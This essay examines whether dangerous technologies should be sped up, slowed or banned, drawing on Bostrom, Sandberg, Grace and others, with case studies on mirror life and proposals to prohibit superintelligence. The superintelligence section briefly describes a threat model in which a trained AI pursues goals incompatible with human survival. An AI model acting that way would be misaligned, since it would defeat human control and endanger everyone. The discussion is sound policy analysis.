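# Which Technologies to Speed Up or Slow Down: Marginal Reasoning about Existential Risk

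## Whether a technology is good and whether it should come sooner

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defined an existential risk as one that, if things went badly, would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers a civilisation that survives but can never develop again. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* keeps both halves and specifies that the potential is for "desirable future development".

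Bostrom judged in 2002 that the greatest existential risks on the scale of a century or two come from human activity, and many of them from technologies that nobody had yet built. His list included self-replicating nanotechnology (machines the size of bacteria that could eat up the biosphere), engineered viruses, and a badly programmed superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any person. Strategists of existential risk increasingly ask what would change if such a technology came a little sooner or a little later, or if different people controlled it. This question is narrower than whether the technology is good or bad, or whether the world should have it at all.

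Deciding whether a technology should come sooner means comparing trajectories, or whole paths of development. A trajectory includes which technologies arrive, when, in what order, at what speed and under whose control. Two trajectories can produce the same inventions but differ in whether anyone survives to use them.

### Two questions and two answers

Judging whether a technology is good overall means comparing a world that has it with a world that never gets it. Whether it should come sooner depends on a marginal effect, which is how much a small change in the technology's timing or conditions would change the expected outcome, given what everybody else will do.

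Whether a technology is good and whether it should come sooner are only loosely connected. Let V(t) be the expected value of the future if the technology arrives in year t, V(never) the value if it never arrives, and t₀ the year in which people currently expect it. The overall verdict is V(t₀) − V(never), while the marginal effect of one year's delay is V(t₀ + 1) − V(t₀). These expressions share only the term V(t₀), so knowing how the expected world compares with one that never has the technology puts no limit on how it compares with one that gets it a year later.

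Two invented cases illustrate this. Technology X is worth 50 points overall, on any chosen scale for the value of the future, but its safeguards are not ready, so each year it arrives early reduces that value by 5 points. Technology Y is worth −50, and nobody can prevent it. Only a few well-equipped laboratories could build Y at first, but the number of possible builders grows as tools get cheaper. If Y arrives early, the world has some time to work out controls while there are few builders to control, so each year it arrives early reduces the loss by 2 points.

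| Value compared with a world that never has it | A year early | On the expected date | A year late |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | +45 | +50 | +55 |
| Y | −48 | −50 | −52 |

X is good overall but worth delaying, while Y is bad overall but worth hastening. An enthusiast who correctly judges X to be good, and so speeds it up by a year, makes the world 5 points worse. A campaigner who correctly judges Y to be bad, but only delays it by a year, makes the world 2 points worse. Both are right about whether the technology is good, but wrong to infer from that whether it should come sooner.

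The table covers a change of one year in each direction, and its results should not be extended to much larger changes. Suppose the first year's delay of X gains 5 points, the next gains 4, and so on down to nothing in the sixth year, by which time the safeguards are in place. From the seventh year on, each year of delay loses 1 point, because people go without the benefits and remain exposed to other dangers that X would have removed. A delay of five years gains 15 points. A delay of fifty years loses 29, which leaves X at +21, still better than never having it but much worse than having it on the expected date. So one can consistently favour a one-year delay and oppose a fifty-year one, and evidence for the short delay doesn't support the long one.

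Bostrom reaches a similar result in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, where he models the arrival of superintelligent AI from a person-affecting stance, which judges outcomes by how they affect particular people and so gives great weight to those alive now. For many settings of the model, the best plan is to reach the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, though he adds that badly implemented pauses could do more harm than good. This result depends heavily on the stance. *Superintelligence 27*, an online reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, notes that a person-affecting view favours speed because people now alive may die within the century and advanced technology might save them. Someone who follows the rule of thumb Bostrom proposed in 2002, to maximise the probability of avoiding existential disaster, has no such reason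 to hurry, and a decade's wait matters very little to them unless it changes the odds of disaster. The sign of a marginal effect can therefore depend on what V measures.

### Why the verdict is a poor guide to action

Few people can act on an overall verdict about a technology. Bostrom's essay *Nanoethics and Technological Revolutions* (2006) lists people who might play a part in a technological revolution: inventors, funders, users, regulators, policy-makers, opinion leaders and voters. A funder can bring a result forward by a year or two and a regulator can hold a product back, but hardly any of them can prevent the technology altogether. Bostrom had made the same point in 2002 about technologies with large commercial potential. He thought that with many independent powers in the world and limited surveillance, someone would almost certainly evade a ban, but that "we" can affect the rate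 of development and perhaps the sequence. He added that the extent of this power depends on how one defines "we". If a laboratory stops work for a year while a rival is three months behind, it delays the technology by only about three months and also changes who gets there first. This is why the phrase "given what everybody else will do" belongs in the definition of a marginal effect.

Whether a technology is good overall matters again once somebody has a real chance of preventing it. Suppose a campaign against Y has a probability p of stopping it for good and otherwise only delays it by a year. Success gains 50 points and failure loses 2, so the campaign is worth running if 50p is greater than 2(1 − p), which means p must be above 1 in 26, or a little under 4 per cent. Because this threshold is so low, anyone who wants to hasten a technology like Y must be very confident that nobody can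 stop it. Bostrom's technology completion conjecture would, if true, justify much of that confidence. It holds that unless research effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that is possible.

Pausing X for a year gains 5 points, but a pause can become permanent, which would lose 50. If the chance of that is q, the pause is worthwhile only if 5(1 − q) is greater than 50q, which requires q to be below 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. So the question of whether a technology should come sooner can replace the question of whether it is good only where a small change in timing will stay small.

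Bostrom's definition of existential risk implies that technology as a whole is good. Humanity would permanently lose its potential if it never developed technologically, so "technological arrest" would itself be an existential disaster. Bostrom wrote that humanity has no chance of avoiding existential disaster without technology and some chance with it, although technology now creates the greatest risks. This overall judgement does not help a ministry decide whether to fund a nanotechnology programme this year or in ten years.

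Single technologies have mixed effects, so people struggle to reach a verdict on them. Bostrom's 2006 essay gives the example of movable type, which fuelled the Renaissance, the Reformation and the scientific revolution. A few centuries later, printers used an improved version to produce *Mein Kampf*. Agriculture made populations explode while nutrition and quality of life declined, at least initially, and the denser populations then sped up cultural and technological development. In *Differential Technology Development*, Anders Sandberg points out that the aeroplane brought the possibility of bombing. He also notes that nuclear explosives, which engineers once planned to use in large civil works, had consequences for international conflict that were far harder to foresee than their use as a weapon. People can argue indefinitely about the net "valence", as Sandberg calls it, of such inventions.

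Michael Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) collects cases where well-informed people disagree about whether a technology protects or endangers. A working shield against long-range missiles protects a country but also leaves it with less to fear from retaliation, and many analysts of the American "Star Wars" programme thought this would make the country more likely to strike first. Some people see brain-computer interfaces as a way for humans to keep up with advanced AI, while others see them as a way for companies or governments to dominate individuals. Even a vaccine can help an attacker who denies it to the other side, though Nielsen thinks vaccines are clearly protective overall. He was struck that people he talked to often reject any claim of ambiguity, some because they find a technology obviously defensive and others because they find it obviously offensive.

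Nielsen aimed these examples at differential technological development, the policy of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up those that reduce their risks. That is already a policy about timing, so his objection applies to the marginal question as well as the overall one. Asking the marginal question does not remove the ambiguity, though it probably narrows it in some cases. To decide whether a missile shield should come in ten years or in twenty, analysts need to judge whether a first strike would be more likely with a shield introduced among the arsenals and doctrines likely to exist in ten years or among those likely in twenty. They can do this without settling whether shields make the world safer for all time. They would still disagree, but about a particular situation of which they know something. Nielsen allows that it is often reasonably clear whether current technologies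 add to risk or reduce it, and gives flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering as examples. His worry concerns the long-run effects of new technologies, which strategists of existential risk care about most.

### How the idea developed

Sandberg finds an early case of people acting on something like this idea in China's Warring States era. The followers of Mo Zi tried to dissuade rulers from attacking their neighbours, and they also developed and spread knowledge of defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

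The modern term comes from Bostrom's 2002 paper, which called for "trying to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", particularly technologies that lessen the hazards of others. The same passage discusses superintelligence, a real case that partly resembles technology Y, though Bostrom did not hold that it was bad overall. He wrote that superintelligence has its own dangers, which humanity will have to face "no matter what", but he still thought early arrival desirable. A superintelligence could give advice on policy, and it would speed up progress in nanotechnology, which would shorten the period between the first dangerous self-replicating machines and an adequate defence against them. Bostrom could argue for hastening superintelligence without assuming it was safe, because he thought that its dangers were unavoidable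 and that it could reduce others.

Rereading the passage two decades later, Nielsen found the step about nanotechnology "not obvious at all". If superintelligence helped the makers of weapons more than the makers of defences, its early arrival would make matters worse. He also suspected that the conclusion partly reflected its period. Around 2002 many people worried publicly about nanotechnology and fewer about AI. By 2024 the reverse was true, and he doubted that many people would still count work on superintelligence as a way of reducing risk, though he added, with some unease, that he was coming to think it at least plausible that such work might prove essential. His objection is fair, and it shows how much a marginal judgement depends on estimates of all the other risks. Someone who shares Bostrom's 2002 view of the dangers of superintelligence but worries less about nanotechnology can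 reach the opposite conclusion about timing.

In essays from 2006 and 2007, Bostrom discussed how little anyone can know at the start of a technological revolution. In the 2006 essay, he suggested that ethicists imagine applying their present methods of assessment to earlier revolutions as they began. The exercise might make ethicists more modest about predicting long-term consequences and more attentive to the further technologies that a first one makes possible. After the launch of Sputnik, for example, American work on a communication system that could survive a nuclear attack produced the network that later became the Internet. An assessor in 1958 who asked only whether the military project was good would have missed most of what mattered about it.

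Bostrom (2007), in *Technological revolutions*, named several difficulties, including the unpredictability of long-term impacts, "the problematic role of human agency" in bringing revolutions about, and the way revolutions reshape culture and perhaps human nature. The change in culture does the most to make an overall verdict difficult. If a technology alters what people value, those who live with it and those who never had it may judge the outcome by different standards, and it is unclear whose standards should decide. This problem is much smaller when judging whether the technology should arrive a year sooner or later.

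Chapter 14 of *Superintelligence* words the principle more fully, and *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, a seminar handout that maps the book's arguments, reproduces the passage. Bostrom now wrote of retarding the "development" of dangerous technologies, where in 2002 he had written "implementation", and he singled out those that raise the level of existential risk. The technologies to accelerate included those that reduce existential risks posed by nature and those that reduce risks from other technologies. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Superintelligence odds and ends III* (2014), remarked that the book's question of whether faster or slower progress improves humanity's chances of survival is complicated. For example, the handout lists cognitive enhancement as a danger, because smarter people might get to superintelligence sooner, and also as a protection, because they might be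 better at working out how to control it. The reading group's summary lists conditions under which promoting brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a human brain on a computer) looks better. One is a preference for superintelligence to arrive "neither very early nor very late", which can't be expressed as a verdict for or against superintelligence.

In 2022 Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues released a paper meant to carry the idea beyond the limited community that had discussed it until then. To their knowledge, it was the first academic article to set out the principle comprehensively. They considered calling the principle "responsible innovation sequencing" or "differential progress" but stayed close to Bostrom's term. They credited the concept to *Superintelligence*, as Sandberg, a co-author, did again in his own chapter, though the term and a definition had both appeared in print twelve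 years before that book. Sandberg quotes their wording as "Leverage risk-reducing interactions between technologies by affecting their relative timing." Bostrom's versions had asked the reader to sort technologies into dangerous and beneficial ones first. Sandbrink and colleagues dropped that step, so a person can follow their version without deciding whether any of the technologies is good, as long as they can tell how one affects the risks of another. Nielsen's examples suggest that this is often hard too.

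### The Collingridge dilemma

The Collingridge dilemma complicates all of this advice about timing. Named after David Collingridge, a writer on the control of technology, it holds that people have the most influence over a technology when they know the least about it. Early on, few people depend on the technology and its design is still open, but its effects have yet to appear. By the time they appear, companies have invested in it, users have built habits around it, and change is expensive. Sandberg concludes that stakeholders are rarely aware of a technology when they could influence it most.

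The dilemma affects both overall and marginal judgements, though perhaps not equally. A decision to delay a technology by a year comes up for review after that year, when there is more evidence, and Nielsen recommends that independent people from different backgrounds regularly re-evaluate such judgements. A decision to build or renounce a technology is harder to revise. But influence declines as the years pass, so a strategist who waits for good evidence about whether a delay would help or harm may no longer be able to bring one about.

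One argument from *Superintelligence*, as the handout reconstructs it, would avoid the dilemma by making society notice the danger earlier. It holds that the risks of machine superintelligence are great and that reducing them will take a period of serious preparation. That preparation will begin only when broad sectors of society take the prospect seriously, which will happen only once a large research effort is under way. The earlier the effort begins, the longer it will take to succeed, because it starts with less enabling technology. An early start therefore allows more time for preparation, which is better, so the research effort should begin. The handout lists this as an argument against slowing development, though on the same page the premise that the risks are great also supports slowing it.

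The argument is valid enough, but two of its steps are doubtful. Society might come to take the danger seriously without a research effort, for example after a public warning or an accident with a weaker system. The claim about enabling technology is also vaguer than it looks. If starting the effort ten years earlier makes it succeed four years earlier, society has six more years to prepare. If it succeeds ten years earlier, society gains no time to prepare, and superintelligence arrives in a world that has had ten fewer years to make progress on everything else.

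## Whether a dangerous technology can be stopped

People who propose stopping a technology are often told that it can't be done. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagines a policy-maker who wants to cut funding for a research field because something dangerous might eventually come out of it. Scientists tell her that this is futile, because if a technology is feasible somebody will develop it, and the more powerful it promises to be, the more certain this is. Katja Grace (2022) quotes the passage in *Let's think about slowing down AI* and notes that Bostrom apparently rejects the view. But Bostrom's technology completion conjecture comes close to it, and many people who prefer to argue about timing rely on something similar. They reason that if a dangerous technology will come anyway, people can choose only when it comes and in what circumstances.

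### The technology completion conjecture

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) conjectures that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", then "all important basic capabilities ...". He used the same wording in *Superintelligence*. A technology counts as possible if it is consistent with physical laws and material constraints. A capability is something people can do, such as flying, and not the particular machine they do it with. Bostrom gives no date by which this will happen, and he points out that people may obtain a capability without ever using it.

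He finds the idea plausible because research has many routes to the same place. A government that funds one field and starves another will change which capabilities come first. The neglected ones still arrive later, either by an indirect route or because better instruments and understanding have made the direct route so easy that "even a tiny effort will succeed". The argument against bans then runs as follows:

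1. A dangerous technology would provide an important basic capability, and it is physically possible.
2. Research in general will not effectively cease.
3. By the conjecture, somebody will therefore obtain the capability.
4. So a ban can change only when this happens, who does it and what else the world has by then.

Bostrom does not claim to have proved the conjecture, and he names two ways it could be false. Some capability might be possible but too difficult to reach even with indefinitely long effort. Or people might never develop a technology they could have developed, even as they keep researching other things. A permanently successful ban would be an example of the second. Anyone who cites the conjecture to show that permanent bans must fail is therefore assuming the conclusion, unless they have separate evidence that bans fail.

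The first premise is also weaker than it looks, because a dangerous technology may offer nothing important that people couldn't get more safely. Grace adds that people build hardly any of the machines they could build, since most would be worthless. She argues that an AI system that would probably kill its makers is worthless too, so no deep economic force pushes people to build it. She grants that people might still build it by mistake or because they disagree about the danger.

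The usual examples in favour of the conjecture also show long delays. Sandberg mentions Leonardo da Vinci's airscrew, which anticipated the helicopter by a few centuries, and the programmable mechanical calculator that Charles Babbage envisioned in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of Babbage's device by 1991, although workshops of his day could probably have made the parts precisely enough. So a feasible machine can go unbuilt for about 170 years for reasons that have little to do with feasibility. If a ban on a dangerous technology lasted that long, and people used the time to prepare a defence, the ban would have achieved its supporters' aim without disproving the conjecture.

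Sandberg himself reads the conjecture as saying that an advanced civilisation has each significant capability or could get it if anyone needed or wanted it, not that every possible machine will exist. A civilisation that knew how to make a doomsday weapon but never made one would satisfy this version. To argue that somebody will build a technology that people could build, he adds that the wish may belong to one person or a small group, that technical abilities tend to spread and become easier, and that any large population contains outliers.

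He also appeals to the unilateralist's curse, which arises when a single actor can bring about an outcome for everybody. Suppose each of n actors has an independent probability p of misjudging a harmful technology and building it. The chance that at least one builds it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 per cent, that chance is about 10 per cent for ten actors, 63 per cent for a hundred and 99 per cent for five hundred. This is the best argument for pessimism about bans, but a ban can lower both p and n. If penalties and shared evidence cut p to 0.1 per cent, the chance with a hundred actors falls from 63 per cent to just under 10. Controls on rare materials can keep n small. Real actors also read the same warnings, so their mistakes are not independent, which lowers the chance further.

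The premise that research will continue is easier to accept. Outlawing one field would leave the rest of science running, so the conjecture would still apply. But a technology that killed everyone would end research and prevent all later capabilities. Even someone who fully accepts the conjecture therefore has to care which technologies arrive first.

### What happened to earlier bans

Sandberg reviews about fifteen attempts to restrict technologies. In the 1990s the American government limited the export of strong encryption because it worried about crime and national security. The controls largely failed because algorithms and code are easy to carry across a border or send over the Internet. File sharing has survived prosecution all over the world. Innovation in it seems to have slowed, but Sandberg attributes this to competition from cheap streaming services. Drug crime attracts perhaps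 more legal attention than any other kind, yet people still make and use recreational drugs everywhere. Criminal chemists have found new ways to produce fentanyl and designed drugs that the law doesn't technically cover. Prohibition did drastically reduce scientific research on drugs, so it most affected researchers, who were the people least likely to misuse them.

Other bans did better, though Sandberg writes that "none of the bans have been watertight". A United Nations protocol of 1995, in force since 1998, forbids laser weapons designed to blind people. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 to stop a weapon of military interest before anyone had used it in battle. A convention of 1977 forbids hostile weather modification with widespread, long-lasting or severe effects, and militarily useful weather modification still does not exist. Most countries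 banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. A treaty bans chemical weapons, and a fairly effective organisation enforces it. Some states and a few individuals have acquired or used them anyway, but Sandberg thinks the weapons would be far more widespread without the ban.

He finds three conditions that favour success and three that favour failure:

| A ban can work when | A ban tends to fail when |
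|---|---|
| the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious | people can develop it in small, cheap places that are hard to monitor |
| nobody wants it, or only a few do | people have strong incentives to get it |
| one body decides and enforces | many regulators, developers or customers have a say |

Sandberg chose the cases himself and did not measure the conditions, so the table is more useful as a checklist than as a law. It is also unclear how much the bans in the left-hand column achieved. He says the restriction on cloning seems to have succeeded "simply because the demand for the technology is very low". Cloud seeding during the Vietnam War was limited and unreliable, so the governments that renounced hostile weather modification gave up little. Interest in blinding lasers also appears low, and armies have developed weapons that dazzle soldiers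 or blind their equipment, which may partly get around the protocol. Governments agree more easily to ban a technology that few people want, so a list of successful bans will contain many that were easy to obey.

Low demand doesn't explain every case, though. Many governments wanted nuclear weapons, and most of those that began or considered a programme gave it up. The materials are hard to make, which helped, but Sandberg thinks political pressure did more than law to keep the number of nuclear states down. A ban can also reduce demand. Researchers usually work in the open and need grants and reputation, and businesses avoid legal uncertainty, so Sandberg finds that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. Where one builder could harm everybody, a ban that deters the few enthusiasts is worth having even if the other 99 per cent never wanted to build the technology.

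### Valuable technologies that people slowed

To answer the objection about demand, an optimist about bans needs cases where people wanted a technology but held back. Grace lists technologies that she guesses are economically valuable, but where concerns about safety or ethics have drastically slowed research or uptake. They include nuclear energy, fracking, genetically modified food, geoengineering and the genetic modification of humans. She writes that American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. Early researchers on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, organised a moratorium on their own work and then guidelines that prohibited certain experiments.

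Grace also thinks the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people suppose. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939. Bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930. She reasons that if demand that strong led to no serious attempt for eleven years, demand for a dangerous technology need not be irresistible.

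*What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, from her research group AI Impacts, summarises Jeffrey Heninger's studies of three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Geoengineering might bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for a cost of $1–10 billion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has effectively prevented research on it. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but medical ethics boards rarely allow them. Regulators face lopsided incentives, because people blame them for approving something that goes wrong but hardly ever for refusing something good.

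These cases are suggestive, but AI Impacts raises the serious doubt that, although society would have gained from all three technologies, it is unclear how much any single company or government would have. A firm that could not have profited from an earlier vaccine, for example, had little incentive to develop one. AI Impacts' longer list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, separates these three investigated cases from about a dozen that are merely plausible, including nanotechnology, airships and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. Because the incentives were doubtful, the three cases are weak evidence about a technology that would make its owner rich or powerful. They are better evidence that social disapproval, backed by rules that institutions can enforce, will hold back people who have something to lose.

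Most of the technologies on these lists exist somewhere, and Grace doesn't deny it. She objects to treating every limited effect as no effect, such as dismissing a delay because it can't last forever or a regulation because it misses some projects. A one-year delay gives humanity eight billion extra person-years, and using even a tiny fraction of them to make a technology safer could matter a lot. Alliances and public opinion can also change in a year. Restricting the use of a technology can slow its development as well. AI Impacts reports that nuclear power stations at first became cheaper as companies built more of them. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition reduced the number of new stations, so builders learned more slowly how to make them cheap and safe.

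When some developers evade a ban, who they are matters as much as how long the ban delays the technology. Suppose open laboratories would build the technology in ten years and secret ones would need eighteen. A ban that stops only the open laboratories delays the technology by eight years, but the secret laboratories then build it first. If their safeguards are much worse, the delay may not be worth it. The history of drug prohibition suggests that this is a practical concern.

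Grace thinks it is wild to suppose that a halted field of research would never start again. She is probably right about "never", but her examples show that restrictions can last for decades. The ban on strep A trials lasted about thirty years, and opposition to nuclear power has held it back for more than fifty. This is encouraging for people who want to stop a harmful technology, but it also means that restrictions meant to briefly delay a technology that is good overall could hold it back for much longer than needed.

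Society also keeps changing during a long halt. *Safe Stasis Fallacy*, a short online essay, criticises the assumption that if technology stays the same, society will too. Opponents of nuclear power did not campaign for coal, but because economies kept growing, their partial success led people to burn more of it. The essay treats the choice as one between two sets of risks, so the risks of a ban include those of whatever people do instead. It does not conclude that speeding up is generally better.

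### When to prohibit a technology outright

People can judge a flat ban on a technology by its marginal effect, like any other measure, though a ban may look like a return to asking whether the technology is good or bad.

Suppose one branch of research offers benefits worth 1 point and carries a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would do 1,000 points of harm. A ban that only halves the chance of disaster prevents 5 points of expected harm and gives up at most 1 point of benefit, so even a very imperfect ban is worthwhile. Now suppose that nobody can clearly separate the dangerous branch from neighbouring research, and the ban also stops 10 points' worth of that research. The ban then causes a net loss of up to 6 points.

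A prohibition therefore looks best when the dangerous branch can be separated from the rest of its field and has little benefit of its own. The line around it should also be clear, so that researchers know what they may do and inspectors can check that they comply. The case for a ban is stronger when the harm would be irreversible. If the harm is reversible, a government can wait to see what happens and ban the technology later if necessary. If it is irreversible, a later ban can't undo it, whereas a government can still lift a ban that turns out to be unnecessary.

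### Mirror life

Mirror life comes closer to meeting these conditions than any other current case. Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, which are mirror images of each other, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids, and its DNA and RNA from right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the opposite forms, but nobody has made a mirror bacterium, which would consist entirely of these reversed molecules.

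Enzymes, cell receptors and important parts of the immune system recognise molecules by shape, and often cannot act on a reversed molecule. A mirror bacterium might therefore escape the immune systems, predators and medicines that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In December 2024 a group of scientists (38, according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*) published a warning in *Science*, with a 299-page technical report. According to The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, several had regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal, and changed their minds because of their own analysis. The group judged that the ability to make such an organism was at least a decade away and would take major advances and large investment.

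There is no mirror organism to study, so the group bases its case on established biology and experiments with parts of the system. A mirror bacterium would start at a disadvantage because it could use fewer of the nutrients around it. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that British government science advisers think reversed structure might hide a bacterium from the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. So nobody can say with confidence that a released mirror bacterium would cause a catastrophe, but the only direct way to find out is to make one, and the possible harm is irreversible and very large.

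Almost all the known benefits come from mirror molecules, which are safe, rather than from mirror cells. Mirror molecules resist breakdown in the body and tend not to provoke an immune reaction, so they could make longer-lasting drugs. Chemists have worked with them for decades, and The Straits Times, which supports limits on work aimed at mirror life, also supports keeping useful mirror molecules legal. This also weakens the argument from the technology completion conjecture, because if the important capability is making durable medicines, people can obtain it without making a mirror cell.

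The line is clearer for a finished mirror cell than for the steps towards one. A ribosome is the molecular machine that cells use to make proteins. A mirror ribosome would let chemists produce large mirror proteins far more easily, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to build. If regulators forbid only the finished organism, researchers may legally complete nearly every step towards it. Forbidding the ribosome as well would widen the margin of safety but give up some medical research. In *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026), the synthetic biologist John Glass says that nearly everyone agrees about the organism, but Ireland adds that preventing it is proving harder than one might think.

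The United States took a first official step against mirror life on 28 July 2026, in a government-wide policy on high-risk biological research. Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist who supports the policy, notes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026) that a footnote to the list of prohibited work includes mirror organisms. The ban covers federally funded research, and violators can lose their federal money and become ineligible for new life-science grants for up to five years. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese news report from 虎嗅网, says that the administration also wants to manage the risks of privately funded research but needs Congress to pass a law. As of September, no government had passed a law against mirror life, and scientists disagreed over whether to ban the research at this stage.

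The rest of the American policy shows the problems with drawing a vague line. It also bars funding for experiments that could make germs spread more easily or evade immunity, and it applies to all pathogens instead of a fixed list. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, told reporters that the policy could prove both too loose and too strict. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease. Forty projects that officials suspended in 2025 remain on hold, according to 虎嗅网, and about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. These complaints concern the policy as a whole, and the clause on creating mirror organisms is probably one of its clearer parts.

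Three days after the American policy appeared, researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, presented a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life "by anyone, anywhere". RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026) rejects the usual approach of watching a technology develop and managing the harms as they appear, because once one viable organism exists, the knowledge of how to reproduce and modify it could spread quickly. In Sandberg's terms, making the first mirror bacterium takes rare skills and a lot of money, while keeping a culture alive might need only an ordinary laboratory. A ban is therefore most likely to work before anyone has made the first one. The RAND team hopes for a world in which every actor able to create mirror life chooses not to. That would be consistent with Sandberg's reading of the completion conjecture, because people would have the capability but not use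 it.

For now, that choice depends mostly on scientific opinion, which can be powerful but fragile. Climate scientists once avoided geoengineering research in a similar way. AI Impacts reports that the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in the two years after the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Supporters of a ban on mirror life want firmer controls, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and RNA. According to KZ24, *The Economist* has called for countries to withhold funding and limit AI systems that could help with the work. The same article says that the UN Secretary-General's scientific advisers warned in 2026 of potentially catastrophic consequences, and that specialists met in Singapore on 28 September to discuss the problem.

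Inspection may also become easier. Nield reported in November that scientists may now have a way to detect mirror life (*Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity*, 2026). A detector could help researchers notice an escape or identify a suspicious sample. It would help less with verifying a ban, since inspectors would want to find a project before it had produced an organism to detect. To do that, they would need to monitor funding, orders of unusual ingredients, and the work of a fairly small number of capable laboratories.

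### Proposals to prohibit superintelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long worked on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a much more ambitious ban in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that because developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, nobody can control what a superintelligent system would want. They think it would probably want something incompatible with human survival and be able to get it. They propose an international treaty to monitor powerful computer chips, with a threshold of around eight of the most advanced chips of 2024, and to outlaw research into more efficient AI methods. Governments would have to be willing to destroy an illegal data centre by force if all else failed.

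The proposal is so severe because of a view Yudkowsky held before the book. In a passage from 2022 that Grace quotes, he wrote that if the leading developers all refrained, weaker ones would gain the same ability within a couple of years. He thought restraint would only postpone the deadline unless hardware and software progress both stopped worldwide. If a treaty controlled chips but let methods improve, a dangerous system could run on fewer and fewer chips, until inspectors could no longer find them. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want to control both chips and methods.

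The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is less detailed and attracted a much broader group of signatories. The non-profit Future of Life Institute published it with signatures from prominent AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and from many public figures. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no fixed end date, until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support.

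Both proposals aim at an irreversible harm, but the other two conditions for a flat prohibition are harder to meet. Supporters think superintelligence can be separated from useful, narrower AI. Grace suggests that narrower AI could do a lot for medicine and longevity without "agentic scheming gods", and that a society that wants more can build it later, once it knows how. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone now alive will also die if nobody builds superintelligence. From his person-affecting stance, the chance of saving them is far too large a benefit for superintelligence to count as a minor branch of technology. The disagreement depends partly on that stance and partly on how much narrower systems can achieve.

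Checking compliance is the other difficulty. AI Impacts observes that a nuclear power station under construction soon becomes recognisable, but inspectors may struggle to tell a data centre that trains an AI from one that updates a search engine. Yudkowsky and Soares would avoid this problem by regulating chips, which inspectors can count, but their rule would also restrict a good deal of harmless computing. The Statement's target is more precise but would be harder to enforce, because nobody has a reliable test for whether a system in training will turn out to be superintelligent.

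AI also does poorly on the condition that best explains the successful bans. Companies expect to profit from it, and AI Impacts thinks they will capture its value more easily than the builders of nuclear power stations could. Sandberg thinks AI is so desirable that the most plausible way to avoid the danger is to develop ways to make it safe, rather than to restrict it. Grace replies that safety researchers eagerly take on very hard technical problems but dismiss political ones because they are hard. She also doubts that demand for AI would last if people understood the danger. If building superintelligence would probably kill the builder, good information could achieve much of what a treaty would, just as it keeps people from eating sand.

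Self-interest stops people from building a dangerous technology only if the danger is both large and widely believed. Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 95 per cent has no selfish reason to build, but someone who puts it at 5 per cent may think the possible fortune is worth the risk. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would also bind people who think the risk is low, and AI Impacts notes that such a treaty would have little room for error. If a single system could endanger the whole world, a regime that worked as well as the one for nuclear power would not be enough to prevent disaster permanently. It might well delay disaster by several years, which is why Grace can favour trying to slow AI without believing that anyone will stop it for good.

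Some critics of a full ban prefer coordinated pacing, in which developers agree to slow down together. This avoids having to define superintelligence in advance, but developers would still have to decide what evidence would justify going faster. The Statement's signatories face a similar question about lifting their ban. Scientists could study weaker systems and develop theories of how AI systems acquire their goals, but a system much more capable than any they had tested might behave differently. The ban could never end if the consensus required to lift it had to wait for experiments on superintelligence itself, so to lift it, researchers would have to agree on how far they can trust evidence from weaker systems.

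## Why the order in which technologies arrive matters

A ban that delays a dangerous technology by eight years and then fails can still prevent a disaster, if somebody uses those years to develop a protection. Sandberg gives two examples of how a different order could have helped. People could have invented vaccines before they began long sea voyages, and those vaccines could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. And if engineers had developed space rockets before physicists learned about radioactivity, some people might have lived away from Earth by the time anyone built a nuclear bomb, so a nuclear war would have been less likely to end humanity.

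Inoculation complicates the vaccine example. Sandberg notes that people in China were inoculating against smallpox by 1549, and possibly several centuries earlier. If the earlier date is right, a partial protection existed before Columbus sailed, but it did not help the Americas because nobody took it there. A protective technology has to reach the people in danger before the danger does, so when they can use it matters more than when it was invented.

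### Differential technology development

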